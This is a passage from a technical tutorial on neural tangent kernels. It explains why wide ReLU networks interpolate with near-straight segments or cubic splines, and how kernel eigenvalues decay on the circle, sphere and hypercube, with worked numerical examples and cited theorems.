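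The library still works as a reference, but its development has stopped. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the repository as archived and the last code change as 1 March 2024. The newest version on Google's *Releases* page is 0.6.5, a maintenance release. JAX has kept changing, so a new installation may need older versions of Python and JAX. Comparing its output with the matrix entries 3, 5, 2.818 and 1.637 is a quick way to check that the installation, or a hand-written replacement, computes the right kernel.

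## How the kernel shapes the curve between samples on a line

The four points in the opening example could plausibly be joined by a zigzag of straight segments or by a rounder curve. The shape a wide network produces depends on how its kernel $K(x,x')$ behaves as $x$ approaches $x'$. The full ReLU NTK has a corner at $x = x'$, and its interpolant stays close to the zigzag. If gradient descent trains only the output layer, the corner disappears and the interpolant resembles a cubic spline, a curve made of cubic pieces whose slopes and second derivatives match where they meet.

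### Corners in the kernel become corners in the fit

The interpolant is a weighted sum $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_iK(x,x_i)$. For the kernels here, each curve $K(\cdot,x_i)$ is smooth except possibly at $x_i$, so the fit is smooth except possibly at the samples.

Suppose the kernel near $x=x'$ is a smooth function minus $c\,|x-x'|$. As $x$ increases past $x_i$, the slope of $-c\,\alpha_i|x-x_i|$ goes from $c\,\alpha_i$ to $-c\,\alpha_i$, so the fit's slope changes by $-2c\,\alpha_i$. If the roughest term is $|x-x'|^3$ instead, the slope and second derivative stay continuous and only the third derivative jumps, so the curve looks smooth.

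The kernel $1-|x-x'|/\pi$, on an interval of length at most $\pi$, has a corner and nothing else. Any weighted sum of its curves is straight between samples, so its interpolant is exactly the zigzag. The pure cubic case is the natural cubic spline,

$$f(x)=\sum_i\lambda_i|x-x_i|^3+ux+v,\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=\sum_i\lambda_ix_i=0 ,$$

which is cubic between samples and straight beyond the last one on either side. Of all curves through the data, it has the smallest integral of $f''(x)^2$. A Gaussian kernel has no odd power of $|x-x'|$ at all, and its interpolant is smooth to every order.

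### The corner comes from the hidden layer

The full NTK of the previous section is a sum of one term per group of parameters. Write $u=|x-x'|$ and $s=1+xx'$. The angle $\psi$ between $(x,1)$ and $(x',1)$ satisfies $\tan\psi=u/s$, so for nearby inputs

$$\psi=\frac us-\frac{u^3}{3s^3}+\dots$$

The inner weights and biases contribute

$$\frac1\pi(\pi-\psi)\,s=s-\frac u\pi+\frac{u^3}{3\pi s^2}-\dots$$

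and the output weights contribute

$$\frac1\pi\big((\pi-\psi)\,s+u\big)=s+\frac{u^3}{3\pi s^2}-\dots$$

Both contain the corner $-u/\pi$ that the angle produces. In the output layer's term, the extra $+u/\pi$ cancels it exactly and the cubic term is the roughest one left. The hidden layer's term has nothing to cancel its corner, so the full kernel inherits it:

$$K(x,x')=3+2xx'-\frac{|x-x'|}\pi+\frac{2\,|x-x'|^3}{3\pi(1+xx')^2}-\dots$$

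The difference comes from how each parameter changes the function. To first order, a small change in an output weight adds a ramp, which is zero on one side of the neuron's kink and rises steadily on the other. A small change in an inner bias adds a step at the kink. Many small steps can add up to a sharp turn with little movement in the biases. With ramps, the turn is gradual unless some output weights move a long way.

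Lai and colleagues write the same fact as an exact identity, in which the full kernel equals the pure corner kernel $1-|x-x'|/\pi$ plus twice the output-layer kernel.

### How much the segments bend

The closed form also gives the bend of each segment. For $x>x'$, the only part of $K(x,x')$ that is not linear in $x$ is $-\frac2\pi(1+xx')\arctan x$. Differentiating it twice gives

$$-\frac2\pi\left(\frac{2x'}{1+x^2}-\frac{2x(1+xx')}{(1+x^2)^2}\right)=\frac{4\,(x-x')}{\pi(1+x^2)^2},$$

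and for $x<x'$ the sign of $x-x'$ flips. Summing over the samples,

$$f''(x)=\frac{4}{\pi(1+x^2)^2}\sum_i\alpha_i\,|x-x_i|$$

everywhere except at the samples, where the slope jumps by $-2\alpha_i/\pi$.

The coefficients from the previous section for the samples $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are $-0.700$, $1.649$ and $-0.700$. Between the outer samples, the sum is $-1.401+1.649\,|x|$, which is negative for $|x|<0.849$. The curve therefore arches over the straight line on most of each segment, and $f''$ is $-1.78$ next to the centre. This bulge raised the prediction at 0.5 to 0.569. The largest gap between the curve and the line is 0.075, near $x=0.37$.

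With the outer samples at $\pm10$, the coefficients are $-0.0097$, $0.367$ and $-0.0097$, and the sum already becomes positive at $|x|=0.53$. The curve is therefore convex over most of the segment and lies below the line, as shown by the earlier halfway value of 0.411.

On a segment of length $h$ the gap between curve and line is at most $h^2/8$ times the largest $|f''|$ there, by the standard error formula for linear interpolation. More samples make $h$ smaller, but they could also make $f''$ larger, since a rough dataset needs large coefficients. To see why $f''$ stays moderate, split off the pure corner part of the fit,

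$$g(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\Big(1-\frac{|x-x_i|}\pi\Big),\qquad A=\sum_i\alpha_i .$$

The sum in the curvature formula is then $\pi\,(A-g(x))$, and

$$f''(x)=\frac{4\,\big(A-g(x)\big)}{(1+x^2)^2}.$$

The bending therefore depends on the height of the corner part, not its slopes. A dataset that jumps between 0 and 1 has steep slopes but moderate heights, and $g$ produces the jumps without adding curvature.

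For example, with the four points $(0,0)$, $(\tfrac13,1)$, $(\tfrac23,0)$ and $(1,1)$, solving the $4\times4$ system gives coefficients of about $-3.42$, $8.98$, $-9.16$ and $3.61$, which are several times larger than before. They nearly cancel in the sum, and $|f''|$ never exceeds 1.84. The full network's interpolant stays within 0.011 of the zigzag everywhere. At $x=\tfrac16$ it is 0.510, compared with 0.5 for the zigzag and 0.75 for the natural cubic spline.

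Adding samples at $(\pm0.5,\,0.5)$ to the three-point example also shrinks the bulge, reducing the largest gap from 0.075 to 0.034. This is less than the fourfold reduction expected from halving $h$, because the curve bends most beside the peak and the shorter segments there still contain most of that bending. The factor of four appears once $f''$ is nearly constant along each segment.

### The linear-interpolation theorem

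Lai and colleagues turned this into a theorem about trained networks. Take $n$ equally spaced inputs on $[0,1]$, with values equal to a fixed function plus independent Gaussian noise, and a sufficiently wide one-hidden-layer ReLU network that starts at zero output. There are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ such that, after a training time $t>C_1n^2\log n$,

$$\sup_{0\le x\le1}\big|f_t(x)-f_{\text{line}}(x)\big|\le \frac{C_3\sqrt{\log n}}{(n-1)^2}$$

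with probability at least $1-C_2/n$, where $f_{\text{line}}$ joins neighbouring samples by straight segments.

The $(n-1)^2$ in the bound comes from the squared gap between neighbours. The factor $\sqrt{\log n}$ comes from the noise, because the largest of $n$ Gaussian values grows at about that rate and $f''$ grows with the size of the values. The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix determines the long training time, which was already of order $n^2$ for equally spaced points.

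They numerically computed the interpolant for 100 to 1,000 equally spaced inputs with random labels, and the largest gap fell as $1/n^2$. A Gaussian kernel on similar data gave visibly curved segments, so the straightness comes from the neural tangent kernel, not from kernel regression in general.

The theorem establishes what the fully trained network does when samples are dense. This is a problem if the values are noisy, because the curve then fits the noise. With only a few samples, the bound is uninformative because nobody has computed $C_3$, so the curvature formula is more useful.

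### Training that moves only the output weights

In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, Jin and Montúfar (2020) reach a very different conclusion, proving that the limiting curve is a smooth spline. The architecture and loss are the same, and gradient descent again acts on all the parameters.

The theorem assumes the standard parameterisation, the usual way to write a network in code:

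$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^m v_r\,\sigma(w_rx+b_r)+v_0,$$

with inner weights and biases of order one and output weights of order $1/\sqrt m$. The scale factor is inside the random draw of $v_r$ and not in front of the sum. At initialisation the network computes the same kind of function either way, but the gradients differ. The derivative with respect to $v_r$ is $\sigma(w_rx+b_r)$, of order one. The derivatives with respect to $w_r$ and $b_r$ carry a factor $v_r$ and are of order $1/\sqrt m$. Summed over $m$ neurons, the squared derivatives come to order $m$ for the output layer and order one for the hidden layer.

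So the hidden layer supplies only about $1/m$ of the kernel. The whole kernel grows with $m$, so a stable learning rate has to shrink like $1/m$. Jin and Montúfar found the same dependence when they searched for a workable rate by repeated halving. They prove that, for the linearised network, training all parameters and training only the output weights give predictions that differ by order $1/m$ throughout. In their experiment with trained networks, the difference shrank faster, as $m^{-3/2}$.

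The remaining kernel is the output-layer kernel, whose corner has cancelled. A short calculation shows that its norm can be interpreted as a penalty on bending.

A neuron bends the function at its breakpoint $x=-b_r/w_r$. If gradient descent changes the output weight by $\delta_r$, the slope turns there by $\delta_r|w_r|$. Suppose the function should turn by a total of $\tau$ within a short interval. The cheapest way to satisfy $\sum_r\delta_r|w_r|=\tau$, measured by $\sum_r\delta_r^2$, is to make $\delta_r$ proportional to $|w_r|$, and the cost is $\tau^2/\sum_rw_r^2$. Both sums run over the neurons with breakpoints in the interval. For an interval of length $dx$ the turn is $\tau=g''(x)\,dx$, and the sum of squared weights is close to $m\,\zeta(x)\,dx$, where

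$$\zeta(x)=p(x)\;\mathbb E\big[w^2\,\big|\,\text{breakpoint at }x\big]$$

and $p$ is the probability density of breakpoints. Adding up the intervals, the total cost is $1/m$ times

$$\int\frac{g''(x)^2}{\zeta(x)}\,dx .$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters only as far as needed to fit the samples, so it finds the curve through them that minimises this integral. A bend adds less to the integral where many neurons have their breakpoints than where few do.

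Jin and Montúfar prove that, with high probability over the random initialisation, the trained network lies within order $m^{-1/2}$ of the minimising curve, uniformly over the range of the data, after a linear adjustment of the training values. If the network's initial output is not zero, the integral penalises the curvature of the change from the initial function, so the initial function's wiggles remain after training.

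### Initialisation sets the price of bending

The random distribution of the inner weights and biases fixes $\zeta$, and with it the shape of the fit.

Let $w$ be uniform on $[-a_w,a_w]$ and $b$ uniform on $[-a_b,a_b]$. The function $\zeta$ is constant for $|x|\le a_b/a_w$ and falls off as $1/x^4$ beyond that range. If all the samples lie in the range, the penalty on bending is uniform there and the minimiser is the natural cubic spline. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, draws weights and biases from the same uniform range by default. For a single input, $\zeta$ is then constant on $[-1,1]$, which is a good reason to scale the inputs to that interval.

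Gaussian weights and biases with standard deviations $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$ give

$$\zeta(x)=\frac{2\,\sigma_w^3\sigma_b^3}{\pi\,(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2x^2)^2}.$$

When the input weights and biases both have variance one, the penalty on bending is four times as large at $x=1$ as at the origin, and a hundred times as large at $x=3$. Reducing the bias variance to 0.1 raises the ratio at $x=1$ from 4 to 121. Jin and Montúfar trained networks with both settings, and the fits with smaller biases bent more sharply around zero and were straighter elsewhere.

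The curvature formula for the full NTK has the same factor $1/(1+x^2)^2$, because a smooth bend requires neurons with breakpoints nearby, whichever layers are trained.

Jin and Montúfar also show how to produce any positive penalty whose reciprocal has a finite integral. They draw the breakpoints with density proportional to that reciprocal and draw the weights independently of the breakpoints. A practitioner who expects the target to turn sharply in one region could place more breakpoints there. Jin and Montúfar suggest this but don't test it on a real problem.

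The result extends to several input variables. If the inner weight vectors are uniform on the unit sphere and the biases are uniform on an interval wide enough to cover the data, the adjusted fit is a sum of terms $\lambda_i\|x-x_i\|^3$ plus a linear function. With one input variable, this fit is again the natural cubic spline.

### The linear adjustment

Adding a straight line to $g$ does not change the integral of $g''(x)^2/\zeta(x)$, because a line has no curvature. But the network has to move its output weights to produce a line. The theorem therefore applies after a suitable line $ux+v$ is subtracted from the training values, with $u$ and $v$ chosen so that the network does not add a line of its own.

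For the three points and unit Gaussian parameters, the spline that minimises the weighted integral has a second derivative proportional to $(1-|x|)/(1+x^2)^2$ between the outer samples. Fitting it to the sample values gives 0.658 at $x=0.5$. The line to subtract in the adjustment is the constant 1.376. A very wide network in the standard parameterisation reproduces the spline minus 1.376 when trained on the lowered values $-1.376$, $-0.376$ and $-1.376$. When trained on the original values $0$, $1$ and $0$, it predicts 0.641 at $x=0.5$. Ignoring the adjustment therefore causes an error of 0.017 at that point, and increasing the width does not remove it.

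Jin and Montúfar saw the same plateau. They took five samples with values alternating between 1.5 and 0.5, added the line $10x+10$, and trained without adjustment. The distance to the spline stopped falling once the network had more than 1,280 neurons, but the remaining difference was small, even though the line was much larger than the rest of the data. In further tests with one and two inputs and various added lines, the squared difference between adjusted and unadjusted fits was around a thousandth of the squared size of the function, even where their theoretical bound allowed it to be as large as the function. They recommend subtracting an ordinary least-squares line before training, which takes almost no computation and brings the data closer to the theorem's conditions.

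### Straight segments or splines: the learning rates decide

The two theorems describe different kernels, so they do not conflict. Lai and colleagues use the NTK parameterisation, whose factor $\sqrt{2/m}$ in front of the sum lets both layers contribute to the kernel, and the hidden layer's contribution gives the kernel a corner. In the standard parameterisation the hidden layer's contribution vanishes, so the kernel has no corner.

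One can translate between the two by changing learning rates. Write $v_r=a_r/\sqrt m$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on $a_r$ moves $v_r$ exactly as a step of size $\eta/m$ on $v_r$ itself would. So, starting from the standard parameterisation:

- dividing the learning rate of the output weights alone by $m$ gives the full NTK and nearly straight segments;
- dividing every learning rate by $m$ gives the output-layer kernel and a spline.

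Two training runs of the same network, from the same random start and on the same four points, could give predictions of 0.51 and about 0.75 at $x=\tfrac16$, both with zero training error.

The theorems of Jacot, Lee and their colleagues place the NTK parameterisation in the kernel regime. Jin and Montúfar mistakenly remark in passing that it leads to the adaptive regime, where a network departs from its linearisation. All that fails under this parameterisation is the shortcut of training only the output weights.

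If the hidden layer's term enters the kernel with a small weight $\rho$, the expansions give a corner contribution of about $\rho h/\pi$ at distance $h$ and a cubic term of about $h^3/(3\pi)$ near the origin. These are equal at $h=\sqrt{3\rho}$. The fitted curve should be smooth between samples much further apart than this, and straight between samples much closer together. This is only an estimate, but it explains how a network with a barely trained hidden layer can fit a spline-like curve to five points and yet join five thousand points with straight segments.

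Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, had already found that in the kernel regime, training only the outer layer leads to a cubic spline under a suitable uniform initialisation. Outside that regime, they found that networks tend to fit straight segments with corners at the samples. (Jin and Montúfar report a small error in the 2019 paper's formula for the penalty.) By the first theorem, however, a network deep in the kernel regime also produces a zigzag if both layers train, so a zigzag alone does not show feature learning. To tell the cases apart, one has to measure how far the parameters or the kernel moved.

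### Beyond the last sample

To the right of all the samples, every $|x-x_i|$ equals $x-x_i$, and the curvature formula for the full NTK reduces to

$$f''(x)=\frac{4\,(Ax-B)}{\pi(1+x^2)^2},\qquad A=\sum_i\alpha_i,\quad B=\sum_i\alpha_ix_i .$$

This shrinks at least as fast as $1/x^3$, so the slope settles at a fixed value and the prediction approaches a straight line. In the three-point example, $B=0$ and $A=0.249$. The slope is $-0.700$ just past the last sample and approaches $-0.621$ as $x$ grows. The predictions are $-0.672$ at $x=2$ and $-5.70$ at $x=10$.

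The line beyond the last sample, at $x=1$, is less steep than the curve just before it, though. The slope just inside the sample is $-1.146$, and the corner there changes it by $+0.446$ because the outer coefficient is negative. When only the output layer trains, there is no corner, and the slope changes continuously from $-1.331$ at the last sample to $-1.220$ far away.

The splines of Jin and Montúfar have exactly zero curvature outside the data, because their unpenalised linear term forces $A=B=0$ and so makes the numerator above vanish. In a real network the linear term is penalised, so the curve keeps a little curvature outside the data.

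The extrapolation is still not trustworthy, because three samples contain no information about $x=10$. It is straight only because the gradients of ReLU neurons are close to straight lines far from the origin. With Gaussian and Laplace kernels, the prediction returns to zero instead, which the samples don't justify either.

### One dataset, seven fits

The table compares the fits to $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The Laplace kernel is $e^{-|x-x'|}$ and the Gaussian kernel is $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$. Both network kernels use unit Gaussian parameters, and the row for the output layer includes the overall bias, which also trains. (Without it the value at 0.5 is the 0.641 above.)

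| Fit | At a sample | Value at 0.5 | Value at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace kernel | corner | 0.443 | 0.000 |
| Straight segments (pure corner kernel) | corner | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Full NTK | corner | 0.569 | −0.672 |
| Output layer only | jump in third derivative | 0.649 | −1.291 |
| Spline with Gaussian weight | jump in third derivative | 0.658 | −1.376 |
| Gaussian kernel | smooth | 0.675 | −0.553 |
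| Natural cubic spline | jump in third derivative | 0.688 | −1.500 |

The fits with a corner have the lowest values at 0.5, but the corner alone doesn't determine the value. The Laplace kernel has a corner, and its fit still sags well below the straight line. Each Laplace kernel function satisfies $k''=k$ away from the sample it is centred on, so the interpolant satisfies $f''=f$ between samples and is convex wherever it is positive. Between 0 and 1 it equals $\sinh(1-x)/\sinh(1)$. In effect, the Laplace norm penalises height as well as slope, so the curve drops towards zero away from the samples that hold it at a higher value. The full NTK has the same kind of corner, but its smooth part bends the other way.

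Which value is best depends on the function the samples came from. For the triangle $1-|x|$, the true value at 0.5 is 0.5, so the full NTK is off by 0.069 and the output layer alone by 0.149. For $\cos(\pi x/2)$, which passes through the same three points, the true value is 0.707, so the full NTK is off by 0.138 and the output layer alone by 0.058.

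## Which patterns the kernel favours on the circle, the sphere and the hypercube

One can tell which targets suit a kernel by splitting them into patterns that the kernel treats independently. For the ReLU NTK, these patterns are awkward to write down on a line, but on a circle they are sines and cosines, and on the corners of a cube they are products of the input's entries.

### Eigenfunctions and eigenvalues

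Let the inputs follow a probability distribution $p$. A function $\phi$ is an eigenfunction of the kernel, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if

$$\int K(x,x')\,\phi(x')\,p(x')\,dx'=\lambda\,\phi(x).$$

The eigenvector equation of $K(X,X)/n$ becomes this equation as the number of samples grows and the sum over training inputs turns into an average. An error proportional to $\phi$ produces a correction proportional to $\phi$, so with plentiful data gradient flow shrinks that part of the error as $e^{-\lambda t}$.

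When the eigenfunctions $\phi_i$ are scaled to have mean square one, the kernel is $\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x)\phi_i(x')$, and a function $g=\sum_i g_i\phi_i$ has squared kernel norm $\sum_i g_i^2/\lambda_i$. A pattern with a small eigenvalue is slow to learn and adds a lot to the norm, so the interpolant contains little of it. The fit depends on the eigenvalues as well as the eigenfunctions. As Li points out, each choice of weights on the same functions defines a different interpolation method.

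### Sines and cosines on the circle

Place the inputs uniformly on the unit circle and describe each by its angle. The NTK of a fully connected network then depends only on the difference $u$ between two angles. Averaging such a kernel against a cosine returns the same cosine:

$$\frac1{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}K(\alpha-\beta)\cos(k\beta)\,d\beta=\lambda_k\cos(k\alpha),\qquad \lambda_k=\frac1\pi\int_0^\pi K(u)\cos(ku)\,du .$$

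This follows by substituting $\beta=\alpha-u$ and expanding $\cos(k\alpha-ku)$. The sine term integrates to zero because $K$ is even. The same argument works for $\sin(k\alpha)$, so every frequency $k\ge1$ has two eigenfunctions with the same eigenvalue.

How fast $\lambda_k$ falls with $k$ depends on the corner in the kernel. Integrating by parts twice gives

$$\lambda_k=\frac1{\pi k^2}\Big[-K'(0^+)+(-1)^kK'(\pi)-\int_0^\pi K''(u)\cos(ku)\,du\Big].$$

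The last integral tends to zero as $k$ grows, because the cosine oscillates ever faster. If the kernel were smooth at $u=0$, its slope there would be zero by symmetry. The ReLU kernel instead has a corner with slope $-c$, and if it has no second corner at $u=\pi$, then

$$\lambda_k\approx\frac{c}{\pi k^2}.$$

(The bias-free network with one hidden layer does have an equally strong corner at $u=\pi$. The two contributions cancel at odd $k$, which is the defect that appeared on the hexagon.)

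For a concrete case, take one hidden layer with biases that start at zero but train. With the factor $\sqrt{2/m}$ in front of the sum, the kernel is

$$K(u)=\frac1\pi\big[(\pi-u)(1+2\cos u)+\sin u\big],\qquad 0\le u\le\pi .$$

The kernel's eigenvalues for frequencies 0 to 5 are 1.108, 0.703, 0.158, 0.023, 0.017 and 0.008. At frequency 10 the eigenvalue is 0.0021, so a wave of that frequency takes about 330 times as long to learn as one of frequency 1. This preference for low frequencies is called spectral bias. The approximation, here $2/(\pi^2k^2)$, is exact at odd frequencies from 3 upwards and close at even ones from 6 upwards. At frequencies 1 and 2, the true eigenvalues are more than three times the approximate values.

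The $1/k^2$ law also explains the nearly straight segments of the previous section. The kernel norm divides the squared Fourier coefficients of $f$ by $\lambda_k$, which multiplies them by roughly $k^2$. Differentiating $f$ also multiplies its squared coefficients by $k^2$, so at high frequencies the kernel norm penalises $\int f'(x)^2dx$, which straight segments minimise. The output-layer kernel has no corner, so two more integrations by parts give $1/k^4$, and the penalty becomes $\int f''(x)^2dx$, which cubic splines minimise.

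### Spherical harmonics

On the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, applying the same rotation to both inputs leaves the NTK unchanged, so the eigenfunctions for uniformly distributed inputs are the spherical harmonics. These are polynomials in the coordinates, and their degree $k$ is the analogue of frequency. Degree 0 is the constant function, degree 1 consists of the coordinates, and degree 2 includes $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2-x_2^2$. All harmonics of the same degree share one eigenvalue.

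Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, proved a theorem that gives the decay rate for any sufficiently regular kernel of this kind. Write the kernel as a function of the cosine between the inputs, and let the cosine be $1-t$. If the roughest term near $t=0$ is $t^\nu$, with $\nu$ not an integer, the eigenvalues fall as

$$k^{-d-2\nu+1}.$$

A matching term at opposite inputs, where the cosine is $-1$, can strengthen one parity of $k$ and weaken or cancel the other. For small angles $\sqrt t$ is proportional to the angle, so a corner corresponds to $\nu=\tfrac12$ and the rate is $k^{-d}$. The circle is the case $d=2$. The output-layer kernel has $\nu=\tfrac32$, which gives $k^{-d-2}$. The eigenvalues of kernels that are smooth everywhere, such as the Gaussian, fall faster than any power of $k$.

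In high dimension the eigenvalues fall steeply with degree, as $k^{-d}$, but the number of harmonics of degree $k$ grows roughly as $k^{d-2}$. In ten dimensions there are 10 harmonics of degree 1, 54 of degree 2 and 210 of degree 3. If we count each eigenfunction separately, the $i$-th eigenvalue therefore falls only as $i^{-d/(d-1)}$, or about $i^{-1.11}$ in ten dimensions.

### Depth changes the constant

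In the kernel regime, depth increases a ReLU network's preference for finer patterns by only a constant factor. By Bietti and Bach's theorem, the effect of depth depends on how it changes the kernel's corner, which can be calculated from the recursion for deep kernels.

Scale the kernel so that each layer contributes 1 when the two inputs coincide. The tangent kernel then follows

$$\Theta^{l+1}=\Sigma^{l+1}+\Big(1-\frac{\theta_l}\pi\Big)\Theta^l ,$$

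with $\Theta^l=l$ at coincident inputs. For inputs a small angle $\theta$ apart, $\Sigma^{l+1}$ has no corner, and the angle $\theta_l$ inside the network is still close to $\theta$. Each layer therefore keeps the corner it receives and adds a slope of $l/\pi$ to it. With $L$ hidden layers the total is

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+L}\pi=\frac{L(L+1)}{2\pi}.$$

The corner gets sharper with depth but is still a corner, so $\nu$ remains $\tfrac12$. Bietti and Bach conclude that the eigenvalues decay as $k^{-d}$ at every depth, with a constant that grows quadratically in $L$. Since the kernel's value at coincident inputs is $L+1$, the constant grows only linearly relative to the size of the kernel.

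The result changes for a step activation, which outputs 0 or 1, when only the output layer trains. Each layer takes a square root of the small quantity $t$, so $\nu$ halves with every extra layer. On the circle, the rate goes from $k^{-2}$ to $k^{-1.5}$ to $k^{-1.25}$. Bietti and Bach caution that this slower decay is hard to exploit because the gradients of the inner neurons vanish.

Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) checked the ReLU rate numerically in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*. They computed the infinite-width kernel, with biases, on a grid of 5,000 points on the circle and fitted a line to the log eigenvalue against the log frequency.

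| Depth | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1.980 |
| 3 | −1.989 |
| 5 | −1.989 |
| 10 | −1.988 |

The theory predicts an exponent of $-2$ for all four. A finite grid flattens the spectrum a little, because on $N$ points a wave of frequency $k$ is indistinguishable from one of frequency $N-k$, so a slightly shallower fitted slope is not surprising. The fit uses frequencies from 125 to 625, where the asymptotic law should hold. This is good evidence for the exponent, but with only a handful of samples, the frequencies that matter are mostly below ten.

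### The Laplace kernel has the same decay

The Laplace kernel $e^{-c\|x-x'\|}$, which shares the NTK's corner at $x=x'$, is much older and simpler. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* that on the sphere it has the same eigenfunctions as the NTK, and that its eigenvalues decay as $k^{-d}$, the same rate as for the NTK with one hidden layer. For deeper networks they proved a lower bound on the NTK's eigenvalues, and Bietti and Bach's theorem establishes the exact rate. Because the two kernels have the same eigenfunctions and decay rate, exactly the same functions have a finite norm under both.

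In numerical tests, the eigenvalues of a six-layer NTK and the Laplace kernel both decayed with frequency at a log-log slope of $-1.94$ on the circle and $-2.75$ on the ordinary sphere, where the theory predicts $-2$ and $-3$. On 90 small classification datasets, the NTK averaged 81.95% accuracy and the Laplace kernel 81.12%. A version of the Laplace kernel rescaled to grow with input norm, as the bias-free NTK does, reached 81.74%. But the Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues decay exponentially, reached 81.03%, so average accuracy on these datasets is weak evidence about decay rates.

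The NTK and the Laplace kernel have different eigenfunctions off the sphere. Geifman and colleagues show that, for distributions that are uniform on every sphere around the origin, the NTK's eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics multiplied by a linear function of the input's length. The Laplace kernel depends only on the difference between inputs, so its natural patterns are plane waves.

### Equal decay with different predictions

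A decay rate describes the eigenvalues at high frequency. It does not constrain the first few, which matter most when there are few samples. Geifman and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of the two kernels are "not identical even if we correct for shift and scale".

Four samples on the circle make the difference visible. Take $\cos\theta$ at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which gives the values 1, 0, −1 and 0. By symmetry, any kernel that depends only on the angle has the interpolant

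$$f(\theta)=\frac{K(\theta)-K(\pi-\theta)}{K(0)-K(\pi)},\qquad 0\le\theta\le\pi .$$

For the kernel with biases above, this simplifies to

$$f(\theta)=\tfrac23\cos\theta+\tfrac13\Big(1-\frac{2\theta}\pi\Big),$$

which is two thirds of the cosine plus one third of a zigzag. Halfway between the first two samples, at 45 degrees, it equals 0.638. The other kernels give the following values there:

| Kernel | Value at 45° |
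|---|---|
| NTK, one hidden layer, no biases | 0.707 |
| NTK, one hidden layer, biases | 0.638 |
| NTK, two hidden layers, no biases | 0.563 |
| NTK, three hidden layers, no biases | 0.469 |
| Laplace, $c=1$ | 0.356 |

Every kernel in the table has $1/k^2$ decay, though the one in the top row has it only on even frequencies. The true value is 0.707, and the shallow bias-free network predicts it exactly, because it cannot produce odd frequencies above 1. If the samples had come from a zigzag, whose value at this angle is 0.5, the deeper networks would have been closer.

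The spread comes from the leading eigenvalues. Waves of frequency 1, 3, 5 and so on all agree with these four samples, and the interpolant mixes them in proportion to their eigenvalues. The NTK with biases puts 94% of the total on frequency 1, and the Laplace kernel with $c=1$ puts 67% there. At $c=0.4$ the Laplace kernel reproduces the value of 0.47 for three hidden layers, but as $c$ tends to zero its value at 45 degrees rises only to 0.541, so no choice of $c$ matches the shallower networks. Adding a constant to the kernel, or multiplying the kernel by a constant, does not change the formula's result. *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) develops a way to match the two kernels' regression predictions, and is a better guide than the shared decay rate for someone who wants to substitute one kernel for the other.

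Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, proved that raising one eigenvalue while holding the others fixed can only improve how well the kernel learns the corresponding eigenfunction, and can only worsen how well it learns the rest. Two kernels that differ only in one leading eigenvalue can therefore differ in how well they learn every pattern.

The differences shrink with many samples. Bietti and Bach trained kernel classifiers on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, using NTKs with one to four hidden layers. The NTKs reached test accuracies between 98.46% and 98.53%, and the Laplace kernel reached 98.39%.

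### Parity functions on the hypercube

Now let the inputs be strings of $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, with all $2^d$ strings equally likely. These are the corners of a hypercube. For any set $S$ of positions, the parity function $\chi_S(x)$ is the product of the entries in $S$. It equals $+1$ if an even number of those entries are negative and $-1$ otherwise. Yang and Salman (2019) prove in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* that the parity functions are the eigenfunctions of the NTK here, and that the eigenvalue depends only on the number of positions in $S$.

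The proof mirrors the one for the circle. All strings have the same length, so the kernel depends only on $x\cdot y$, which is the sum of the entries of the string $z$ with $z_i=x_iy_i$. Because $\chi_S(y)=\chi_S(x)\chi_S(z)$, averaging over $y$ gives

$$\mathbb E_y\big[K(x,y)\chi_S(y)\big]=\chi_S(x)\;\mathbb E_z\big[\kappa(\textstyle\sum_i z_i/d)\,\chi_S(z)\big],$$

where $\kappa$ is the kernel as a function of the cosine. Reordering the positions doesn't affect the average on the right, so only the size of $S$ counts.

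For $d=3$ and the one-hidden-layer kernel with biases, scaled to inputs of length one, the eigenvalues are 1.029 for the constant, 0.485 for a single entry, 0.157 for a product of two entries and 0.044 for the product of all three. The majority function of three entries is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$, with three quarters of its mean square on the single entries and one quarter on the triple product. The network takes eleven times as long to learn the triple product as the single entries.

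Yang and Salman prove that a product's eigenvalue never increases as its number of entries rises through the even sizes 0, 2, 4 and so on, or through the odd sizes 1, 3, 5 and so on. No such rule holds between even and odd sizes, so a product of more entries can have a larger eigenvalue. For networks with the S-shaped erf activation and no biases, for example, the NNGP kernel has eigenvalue zero on every even size, so it favours products of three entries over products of two. With 32 layers and large initial weights, its eigenvalues on all odd sizes are equal, so it no longer favours simpler patterns among them.

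In high dimension the eigenvalue of a $k$-entry parity is of order $d^{-k}$, and there are about $d^k/k!$ such parities. Yang and Salman show that the sphere and the standard Gaussian distribution have the same leading eigenvalues as the cube in this limit. They use the number of patterns at each degree to argue against relying on asymptotic decay rates at all, because no realistic dataset is large enough to detect the tail of the spectrum. With 576 inputs, the number of pixels in a small image, the patterns of degree 5 alone span about $5\times10^{11}$ dimensions, while ImageNet has about $1.5\times10^7$ images.

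Depth matters for the leading eigenvalues. On the cube with $d=128$, Yang and Salman computed what fraction of the kernel's total weight each degree receives at depths from 1 to 128. The depth that maximises this fraction increases with the degree, and adding more layers beyond it reduces the fraction. They then trained ReLU networks on polynomials of various degrees, and the depth with the lowest validation loss also increased with the degree. They acknowledge that the fraction only roughly predicted the loss. The "deep equals shallow" result concerns the tail eigenvalues, so there may well be a best depth when samples are few.

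### Uneven inputs and general regions

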